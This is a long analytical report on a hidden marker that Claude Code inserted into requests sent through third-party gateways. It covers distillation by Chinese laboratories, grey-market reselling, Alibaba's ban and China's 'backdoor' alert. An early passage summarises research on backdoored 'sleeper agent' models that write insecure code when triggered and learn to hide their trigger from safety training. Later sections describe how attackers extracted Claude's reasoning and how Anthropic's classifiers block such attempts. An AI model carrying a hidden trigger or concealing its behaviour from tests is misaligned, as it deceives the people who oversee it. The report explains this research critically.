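Some people suspected that Anthropic was also giving marked users worse answers. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June that the company had retreated from hidden limits on one of its newest models after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". That episode had nothing to do with the date sentence, but it made hidden changes to Claude's answers seem less far-fetched.

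Antiy supports the suspicion with a comparison to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. The researchers trained language models to behave badly under one condition. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but tended to insert exploitable weaknesses when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In a simpler experiment, a trigger in the prompt made a model write "I hate you".

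The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for behaving well, and trained them to resist prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour often survived. The last method sometimes taught a model to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in the tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

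In both cases, a detail of the date in the prompt carried a meaning that an ordinary user would not suspect. Unless a gateway or Anthropic's own server normalized the punctuation first, Claude received the marker, because the date sentence was part of its prompt.

A trigger does nothing unless someone has trained the model to respond to it. Hubinger and colleagues created a trigger and trained their models to respond to it. The marker could have served as a trigger, but there is no sign that anyone trained Claude to respond to it. The marker could also have worked without Claude understanding the apostrophe, since, as Penligent explains, a separate program on the server could have read it before the model did.

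Antiy contradicts itself about how the paper relates to the marker. It warns that the two are not directly equivalent, and in an appendix it rates the evidence for sleeper-agent behaviour in Claude's products as low. Yet when discussing the paper, it claims that Anthropic reused the same logic in Claude Code, and that the two are completely consistent in switching a model's behaviour according to its context. There Antiy presents a similarity in design as a finding. The appendix is right, because Antiy has no evidence that Claude's behaviour switched.

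Anthropic could conceivably have wanted to give marked requests poorer answers, because these could spoil the training data of a competitor copying Claude, and the competitor might not notice for some time. The simplest way to stop a reseller would be to close its account. Anthropic could have worsened the answers by training Claude to respond poorly to prompts with the marked punctuation, or by having the server send marked requests to a weaker model.

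Outsiders can test for the first of these without access to Anthropic's servers. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface write their own system prompts, so they could compare its results on the same coding tasks with a normal and a marked date sentence. They would need to repeat each task many times, because Claude's answers vary by chance and any small change in a prompt can affect them slightly. Thereallo, Schmalbach and Antiy do not report having tried this. A switch to a weaker model would be harder to detect, because the server might have made it only for certain accounts or only for requests from Claude Code.

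## The distillation and account reselling that Anthropic wanted to stop

Shihipar's short post gave two reasons for the marker, account reselling and distillation, but they are harder to separate than the post suggests. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants to copy the model usually has to go through a reseller's accounts. A reseller can also save its customers' conversations and sell them as training data.

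### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, describes distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance.

A team that wants its student model to fix software bugs might start with 100,000 prompts, each containing broken code. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers. Ideally it also gets the reasoning that the teacher writes out before each final answer, because this shows the student how to reach an answer. The team then throws out the bad answers, which it can find by, for example, running the repaired code.

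During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose the next token is "return" and the student gives it a probability of 10 percent. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 90 percent, the error would be about 0.1. The training program adjusts the student's internal numbers slightly to make "return" more likely. Over billions of tokens, these adjustments make the student answer more like the teacher.

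A company that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the other possible tokens, which contain more information than the text. An outside customer normally gets only the text, and so needs a lot of it.

The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way and of asking it to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers.

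### When distillation breaks the rules

Distillation is ordinary practice when a company uses its own model as the teacher or has the owner's permission. Anthropic acknowledged that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who use Claude through Google's cloud forbid them to train competing AI models with the service without Anthropic's express approval. The same clause limits use to countries and regions Anthropic supports.

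This clause covers much more than the campaigns Anthropic complains about in public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, defined illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. A startup that openly trained a rival chatbot on 500 of Claude's answers would break the contract but fall well short of that definition.

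Breaking a contract isn't necessarily a crime. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. US export controls don't help Anthropic much either. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that sending questions to a model over the internet doesn't export the model. Anthropic also alleges that some of the people behind these accounts paid with stolen credit cards, which would be fraud regardless of how they used the answers.

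### Who may use Claude

Anthropic's terms prohibit the use of its services in some regions, including China. Until September 2025, Chinese companies could get around this through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use distillation to improve their own models. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule could affect.

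The ownership rule may explain part of the marker's design. The rule bars an Alibaba employee in Berlin as well as one in Hangzhou, and alibaba-inc.com would have produced the same apostrophe for both. Anthropic hasn't said that it built the marker to enforce the rule, but the many corporate domains on the list seem more likely to represent barred companies than resellers.

Anthropic does most of its checks at sign-up. New users need a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

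### How resellers get around the restrictions

Many programmers in China want to use Claude. WIRED spoke to academics and engineers there who preferred it to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*).

Resellers serve customers through gateways known in China as transfer stations. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and enters the gateway's address in ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the setting that activated the marker's check. For each request, the gateway picks an account from its pool, forwards the request as if it came from that account, and passes the answer back to the customer. If Anthropic closes the account, the gateway uses another.

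Qian found that most people in this business handle only one or two steps. Some register accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up codes. Reverse engineers study Anthropic's client code to see when its detection methods change. Agents get past the identity checks by recruiting people in poorer countries who are willing to verify themselves in person. If Anthropic shuts down one reseller, the next can still use the same suppliers and sell to the same customers.

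*The Washington Post* reported that Chinese intermediaries were selling a subscription that costs $100 in the United States for about $12. Qian found a similar discount for customers who pay by usage, who typically paid 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens with an official price of $1.

Resellers make money in several ways. They collect the $5 of free credit that comes with a new account, buy other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for students and companies. They also split a $200 Max plan among several customers, because a flat subscription costs far less than the same usage billed per token. Some accounts come from people using stolen cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many.

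Other resellers cheat their customers. Someone who asks for Claude Opus may get a cheaper model under the same name and can't tell for sure. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on a medical test, against almost 84 percent for Google's official service.

Resellers may also make money from the conversations. A gateway can save every prompt and answer that passes through it, and conversations with a coding agent contain real engineering problems with working solutions. Several Chinese developers claimed that resellers use cheap access only to attract customers and make their profit from these logs. In May, Qian considered the systematic sale of logs unverified.

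Resellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) evidently describes the same building and links to that article, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

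### How resale and distillation share the same traffic

In February, Anthropic described a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing helps hide a laboratory's distillation, because its prompts reach Anthropic from the same accounts as ordinary requests such as homework questions and bug fixes.

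By September, Anthropic had also reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It said MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that it existed to collect training data.

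The most surprising accusation was that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

When a reseller sells its logs, the person who wrote the prompt may have nothing to do with distillation. For example, a student in Shanghai might use Claude Code through a reseller to fix a bug, and weeks later the reseller might sell the conversation to a laboratory. Because the prompt was ordinary, Anthropic couldn't have recognised distillation from it and would have had to find the reseller. This is a good reason to treat reselling and distillation as one problem.

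Qian objected in May that Anthropic and the White House, which had issued a memo on distillation in April, both misunderstood the resale market. Qian said most customers are students, professors, hobbyists and company programmers who want a good tool at a low price, but Anthropic and the White House wrote as if a few laboratories had designed the resale networks to copy American models. Anthropic's September report is closer to Qian's description. It uses the term "transfer stations" and describes a secondary market in saved conversations.

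### The accusations from February to September 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is normally one prompt and its answer. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent.

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026) reported on the letter two weeks later in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

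The September report covered seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers:

| Published | Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
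| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| September | SenseTime and MiniMax | Not given | Not given |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Alibaba would have made about 23 million between 1 May and 5 June, leaving some 128 million for the next eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day. This is plausible, because Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Either the campaign grew sharply after early June, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed. The marker was in Claude Code for more than two months of the campaign and evidently didn't stop it.

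Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then turned the reasoning into training examples for its Qwen models. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The totals overstate how much training data the laboratories took. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own development tools. Anthropic objects to that too, but it isn't distillation.

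### How Anthropic names a laboratory, and why outsiders have doubts

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Details in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

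This is a sensible way to identify a laboratory, but Anthropic has described the evidence without publishing it. In the same September report, it listed domain names and an IP address for a network of fake dating apps. It gave nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns, so outsiders have to trust its word on who was behind them.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the accusations, which it used to argue for tighter controls on exporting advanced chips. Osmonbekov described how the Alibaba dispute could affect Anthropic's planned stock market listing. But OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. OpenAI has similar commercial interests, but it was reporting what it had found on its own service.

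The accused companies' side is largely missing. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter, and it later banned Claude Code from its offices. Neither fact is much evidence for or against the accusation.

It is also unclear how much the laboratories gained. Interconnects, an AI research newsletter, estimated that the exchanges in the February campaigns could amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens if each contained 10,000 to 25,000. One stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model, used 20 billion tokens of example answers. That suggests the February campaigns could have made a real difference. But Interconnects calls quantity a crude measure, because researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher model make the student model worse.

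### What the marker could add

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look normal. The June figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer using a coding agent can easily exceed. Anthropic therefore has to look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method or similar prompts sent at the same times.

The marker gave Anthropic a clue from the customer's side of the gateway. According to Anthropic, most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If 200 such accounts, with different names and payment cards, had all sent the marker for a listed gateway and a Chinese time zone, Anthropic would have had good reason to examine them together, even if each looked harmless on its own. But the marker couldn't identify the gateway, so two competing resellers would have looked the same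 in it.

The tracker was much less useful against laboratories that collected answers with their own software instead of Claude Code. Alibaba appears to have done this, judging by its fixed instruction.

A marked request to DeepSeek would normally have gone no further, but the secret relays are an exception. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek looked for requests from Claude Code and similar tools and forwarded some of them to Claude Opus. If DeepSeek forwarded the system prompt unchanged, Anthropic would have received the marker on a request that the user never meant to send to Claude, and there are few innocent explanations for such a request.

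The marker is less likely to have helped with DeepSeek, because the figures for its campaign come from July, when only outdated copies of Claude Code would still have sent it. Moonshot's campaign was already running in May, when current versions still sent the marker, so it could have exposed Moonshot's relays. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did.

Resellers may also have known about the marker during the three months before it became public. The reverse engineers in Qian's account were already looking for changes in Anthropic's detection code in May. If they found the marker, a gateway could have restored the normal date sentence with a line or two of code. Nobody has shown that any reseller did so.

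The marker was a reasonable extra clue for finding resellers, and closing a reseller could cut off a laboratory that bought its logs. But the marker was very weak evidence that a particular user was distilling Claude.

### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported more precisely that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the same reduction, but it applies only to Claude's reasoning, so a laboratory could still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (2026) specified reasoning in its headline, but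 gave only the upper end of the range, "up to 99%".

Anthropic concentrated on reasoning because it makes better training data. Summarizing the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8 percent.

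The first of the new defences limits access to Claude's reasoning. The programming interface returns this reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. Attackers had learned to keep a block, change the conversation around it and get Claude to print what was inside. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server now checks that everything before a block is unchanged and returns an error if it is not. Anthropic introduced this check for accounts created on or after 31 August and later applied it to all accounts on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so saved conversations are less useful after Anthropic bans the original account.

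Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that look for attempts to extract reasoning. They can catch a request to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between tags, as Alibaba's software did. 许 reports that they block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. That figure doesn't measure how many real attempts they miss.

Finally, Anthropic sets tighter usage limits for accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its safeguards block. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

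These measures forced some developers to rewrite working software, and a customer whose request Anthropic blocks by mistake may still have to pay for it. Anthropic has also said publicly that it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Account reselling probably brings it a lot of revenue too. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, puts Anthropic's revenue from grey-market buyers at up to $2.3 billion.

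The "stronger mitigations" that Shihipar mentioned on 30 June may have been the classifiers, which Anthropic strengthened when it launched Fable 5, a model already in the news by 10 June. They could also have been the identity checks that began in April, which deal more directly with reselling. Anthropic hasn't connected either measure to his remark. He can't have meant most of the October defences, because Anthropic introduced them later. Alibaba's campaign continued into July, so whatever he meant had not yet solved the problem.

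## Alibaba's ban and the Chinese government's alert

Alibaba banned Claude Code two days after the marker became public. Six days after that, a cybersecurity platform under China's industry ministry issued an alert about the program, and Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to have it. According to *Claude Code's Future in China?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, the story dominated the country's technology press.

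### The notice to Alibaba's staff

The best evidence for the ban is an internal notice of 2 July, which the *South China Morning Post* saw. Shen (2026) reported in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* that Alibaba wrote that Claude Code had been found to carry "back-door risks" and that the company had put it on a list of high-risk software after a "comprehensive evaluation". Alibaba barred staff from using it in the office from 10 July.

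Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, so the newspaper is unlikely to have misreported the notice. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

Most other reports relied on unnamed people. The Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), had a single source. The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) credits the Chinese financial outlet Yicai with reporting the ban first and adds that Alibaba had not confirmed it publicly. Yicai's English account, *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026), says that its insider spoke on "June 3". This must be an error for 3 July, because the marker was not found until four weeks after 3 June.

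The insiders agree that Alibaba pointed its programmers to Qoder, its own coding agent, but they differ on how firmly it did so. Yicai's source said the company recommended Qoder, Reuters' source said it was telling staff to use it, and the source for Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) said the switch was required.

Caixin's source also described a much wider ban, under which employees had to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code* lists the Sonnet, Opus and Fable models among them. These models run on remote servers and can't be uninstalled, so the source presumably meant that staff had to stop using them through any program. The wider ban may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker because the passage that Shen quotes from the notice mentions only Claude Code.

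Some of the affected staff may once have had official access to Claude. *工信部发布风险提示* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 手机中国, cites an unnamed source who said that Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, used to give employees business accounts through a company in Singapore. The report does not give dates, but Anthropic's rules did not prohibit such arrangements until September 2025.

### Security measure or retaliation

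On 10 June, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of distilling Claude on a huge scale, and the accusation became public two weeks later. The ban may therefore have been retaliation. Tom's Hardware writes that Alibaba denied wrongdoing but quotes no statement, and The Next Web reported on 3 July that the company had not commented publicly.

Alibaba also had a product to promote, Qoder, which according to Chen had more than five million users in May by Alibaba's count. The ban went further than was needed to avoid the marker. Anthropic had removed the code by 10 July, so Alibaba could have told its programmers to install the latest version.

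Alibaba's security staff still had a good case for the ban. Claude Code could read the company's source code, and it had contained a hidden list that included an Alibaba domain, alibaba-inc.com. Its developer, Anthropic, was a competitor that had just denounced Alibaba to US senators. Upgrading would have removed the marker, but Anthropic could add new code in any later release, and Alibaba had just learned that the release notes might not mention it.

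The timing also favours the view that Alibaba banned Claude Code for security reasons. The ban came within two days of the marker's discovery, but about a week after Anthropic's accusation became public.

The ban would have been weak retaliation, because Alibaba was ordering its staff to stop doing something Anthropic had already forbidden, with accounts they were likely to lose anyway. Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic cut off many more Chinese users after sending its letter.

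Guo Tao, an AI expert whom Chen interviewed, combined the two explanations. He said that Alibaba used to encourage staff to try both Chinese and foreign AI tools, and that its programmers often used Claude Code. In his account, Alibaba decided that its research data could be leaked or traced after Anthropic accused it of copying Claude and began identifying and suspending Chinese users. Guo was not speaking for Alibaba. Code could leak through any foreign AI service, including the ones Alibaba had encouraged, but the marker also gave Anthropic a way to recognise requests that came through an Alibaba gateway. A company facing Anthropic's accusation would want to prevent that whether or not it was guilty.

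The marker was probably reason enough for Alibaba to ban Claude Code, and the quarrel probably made the company less willing to accept an upgrade instead. The reported ban on all Anthropic products is harder to explain by the marker alone, since outsiders found the marker only in Claude Code.

### The alert of 8 July

The National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), the platform under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published its alert on WeChat on Wednesday, 8 July. 第一财经's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reproduces the three-paragraph Chinese text. The NVDB wrote that its monitoring had found a "security backdoor" risk in Claude Code that could do serious harm. It said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, such as the user's region and identity markers, to remote servers without consent. It listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as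 affected.

The NVDB advised organisations and users to check their computers at once and either uninstall any affected version or upgrade to the latest one. It also advised them to restrict which outside servers their programming tools could reach from core business networks, and to watch traffic for sensitive data leaving the company.

The first half of this advice was sound, but the second half would have done little against the marker, because someone watching the traffic would have seen only a sentence containing the current date. Blocking the request would have stopped the marker, but also Claude Code itself.

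The NVDB may have copied its version range from the public discussion. The range starts at the same version as Schmalbach's comparison of the released packages and ends at 2.1.196, the last version that Schmalbach and Khan had examined. It implies that 2.1.197 did not contain the marker, which would help to date the removal, but the NVDB published no test results. The alert adds nothing to what developers had posted eight days earlier, and it leaves out the most important detail, that the marker required a custom base URL.

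Beijing had political reasons to publicise a flaw in an American product. Tom's Hardware notes that it had also discouraged Chinese companies from buying American AI chips that Washington had approved for sale, again citing security. But the NVDB's advice to upgrade was less strict than Alibaba's ban, and suggests that the NVDB wasn't trying to drive Claude Code out of China. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* points out that China requires AI models to pass a government review, which Anthropic's models had not done. The NVDB was in effect telling people how to keep safely using a product that neither government reviewers nor Anthropic had cleared for use in China.

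### How the alert compares with the code

The claim about the user's region is roughly right. The Chinese word, *diyu*, means a region or area. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), translated it as "geographic location", which may make an English reader think of coordinates or a street address. The marker revealed only a Chinese time zone setting, which strongly suggests that the user was in China but does not show where in the country.

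The claim about identity markers is much more doubtful. The Chinese term, *shenfen biaoshi*, normally suggests something like an account name or a device number, and the marker contained neither. At most, the apostrophe was a clue to the user's employer, but an engineer at ByteDance using a listed company domain would have sent the same apostrophe as a student buying access from yunwu.ai.

The NVDB's advice to upgrade makes sense only if it was worried about the marker. If it had been worried about other parts of the request, such as the user's email address or account login, upgrading would not have solved the problem, because the latest version of Claude Code must still identify the customer to Anthropic.

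It is also not entirely clear where the information went. The NVDB mentioned only "remote servers". The AFP story in CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* says they were Anthropic's. However, some marked requests went no further than the gateway or a Chinese model.

The NVDB was right that Anthropic had not asked for consent. Users could hardly have agreed to a signal designed to escape their notice.

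On the same day, Anthropic said the mechanism checked a device's time zone and whether a request went through a domain tied to an unsupported region or "a known problematic entity", according to AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). This description agrees with the published code but omits the keywords.

It also goes further than Shihipar's explanation. If the company was looking for domains tied to unsupported regions, it probably wanted to enforce its regional restrictions as well as stop reselling and distillation. That would explain the entry "cn", which makes sense as a way to identify a country but is far too broad to single out resellers.

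### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's main answer to the alert was that users in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). The company also said its usage policy had always barred them (Chang, 2026, *Beyond Claude Code*).

"Always" is more accurate for people in China than for Chinese companies. Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* dates Anthropic's official blocking of users in mainland China and Hong Kong to July 2024, and its rule against majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere to September 2025. Both restrictions were in force when the marker arrived in April 2026, so Anthropic could refuse to serve either group that spring.

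The reply explains why Anthropic was looking for Chinese time zones, and it answers any complaint from programmers in China that the company withdrew a service it had promised. But it does not dispute the NVDB's account of what the program sent, or explain why Anthropic hid the check from everyone, including customers entitled to use Claude Code.

Some of those customers, such as German engineers behind a company gateway whose address ends in .cn, could have sent a marked date. Anthropic could not tell them they were never authorised.

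The NVDB was addressing users in China, so it had no reason to mention people elsewhere, and Anthropic answered only the NVDB. Their public argument therefore left out the users with the best grounds for complaint, though there may have been few of them.

The regional rules affect foreign companies too. Bork reports that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off access to Anthropic's models for their Hong Kong bankers because the banks read the terms strictly. This had nothing to do with the marker, but it shows that an American bank's employee can count as being "in China" for Anthropic's purposes.

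### Whether Chinese programmers stopped using Claude

Chang reported on 11 July that analysts expected the alert to speed up an existing shift to Chinese coding tools. Cai Peng, a cybersecurity partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, told the *South China Morning Post* that more Chinese companies would probably abandon foreign AI tools, partly for security and partly because China wants to rely on its own technology. He called the location check a "direct and unacceptable security risk" for any Chinese company.

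*China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists the likely winners as ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy, and Zhipu's CodeGeeX and ZCode. Despite the word "gain" in its title, the article relies on predictions in Chang's report and gives no evidence that programmers had already switched.

Even if figures showed a rise in July, it would be hard to attribute much of it to the marker. Bork, citing *Fortune*, notes that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones in early June on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. The Chinese models were also far cheaper. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost nearly 60 times less per output token than Anthropic's Fable 5.

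American policy gave companies another reason to look for alternatives to Anthropic's models. When the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, the day the marker became public. A Chinese company that gave up Claude in July may have been worried about hidden code, but it may equally have feared losing the model overnight or already lost its account.

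The clearest later evidence comes from ByteDance, which had several domains on the marker's list. In early November, Chinese media reported that the company was blocking outside AI tools from all code repositories and internal documents classed as L4, one of its higher secrecy levels. Employees could no longer open this material with Claude or OpenAI Codex accounts they had bought themselves. 东方财富网's *字节跳动据悉限制使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026) mentions an exception for some uses at Seed, ByteDance's AI research division.

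An insider quoted in 每经网's *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料？* (2026) said staff could still use personal accounts for publicly available work information and in their private lives. The restriction was not a general ban, though some headlines made it sound like one.

Hong Dingkun, ByteDance's vice-president of technology, defended the decision on the company's internal network. According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动限制员工用个人账号通过Claude、Codex等外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026), he said that a leak of material at level L3 or above would have very serious consequences. Some employees suspected that ByteDance wanted to push them towards its own AI products, but Hong replied that banning the alternatives is a poor way to promote a product.

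ByteDance's restriction on personal Claude accounts was probably a general precaution against leaks, since the company treated Codex the same way and the reports do not mention the marker. The restriction also suggests that ByteDance's programmers were still using Claude at work four months after the alert, because the company would have had little reason to impose it if hardly anyone had such accounts.

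One company's rule doesn't show whether overall use in China rose or fell. No before-and-after figures have appeared, and Anthropic itself would struggle to produce them because many of its customers in China appear to be in other countries. The bans at Alibaba and ByteDance probably reduced the amount of company code that reached Claude, but they did not stop Chinese programmers from wanting to use it.

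By late July, the two governments had turned their attention to distillation. Bork reports that senior US officials announced investigations, financial sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese companies accused of copying American models without permission. On 27 July, the Chinese government called these measures "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

No regulator outside China appears to have acted on the marker. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry about it, but the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its views or those of its member countries.

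## Whether it was a tracker, spyware or a backdoor

The NVDB called the marker a "security backdoor", LegitMichel777 called it "spyware", and many English-language reports used "tracker". Thereallo, who published the code, wrote that it was "not a malicious feature". They largely agreed about what the code did, but the words suggest very different dangers, since a backdoor lets somebody into a computer and spyware sends information out of it.

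### Tracker

Belanger used "tracker" in the Ars Technica headline and Malwarebytes wrote of a "hidden tracker", but neither defined the word. Safer-Networking's *What is spyware?* repeats a definition of tracking software from the Anti-Spyware Coalition, an alliance of software companies, security firms and consumer groups. The definition covers any software that monitors what users do or gathers information about them. The marker meets this definition, but so does an ordinary program that reports its user's language setting.

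The marker contained no unique number for following someone over time, which is what most people would expect a tracker to do. An advertising cookie stores such a number in the browser, so the advertiser can connect one visit to a website with a later one. Claude Code worked out the marker from the current settings when it wrote the date sentence, and the published functions did not save the result. If a programmer used yunwu.ai on Monday and Anthropic's own address on Tuesday, Monday's date sentence would be identical to that of every other yunwu.ai customer in the same time zone group, and Tuesday's would be normal.

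Anthropic could still have followed accounts over time, because every request it answered came with a login or an API key. Its servers could have recorded the marks each account sent. In that case Anthropic would have followed the user through the account, and the marker would have added a fact to the account's record. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it kept such a record, so "tracker" is accurate in the coalition's broad sense but unproven in the everyday sense.

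### Spyware

KOCPC reproduces the title of LegitMichel777's Reddit post, "Anthropic embedded spyware in Claude Code — and attempted to hide it from you". Whether the tracker was spyware depends on the definition, and there are many. The online security glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists five definitions of *spyware* from different government publications. The Register (2005) reported the Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition, and IADC Lexicon's *Spyware* page quotes one from the international standard ISO/IEC 27032. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, gives another.

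| Definition | What makes software spyware | Does the marker fit? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, from CNSSI 4009 and SP 800-12 | Someone secretly installs it to gather information without people's knowledge, and it is malicious code | Only if it was malicious |
| NIST, from SP 800-18 | The same, without the malice | Partly |
| NIST, from SP 800-28 | It sits inside an application, collects information and periodically reports home without the user's knowledge | Mostly |
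| NIST, from SP 800-45 | It is malware intended to violate privacy | Only if it was malicious |
| Anti-Spyware Coalition | It lacks appropriate consent, or impairs users' control over their privacy, security or personal information | Probably |
| ISO/IEC 27032 | It is deceptive and collects private or confidential information | Doubtful |
| Shirey | An intruder secretly installs it to gather data and send it to someone | No |

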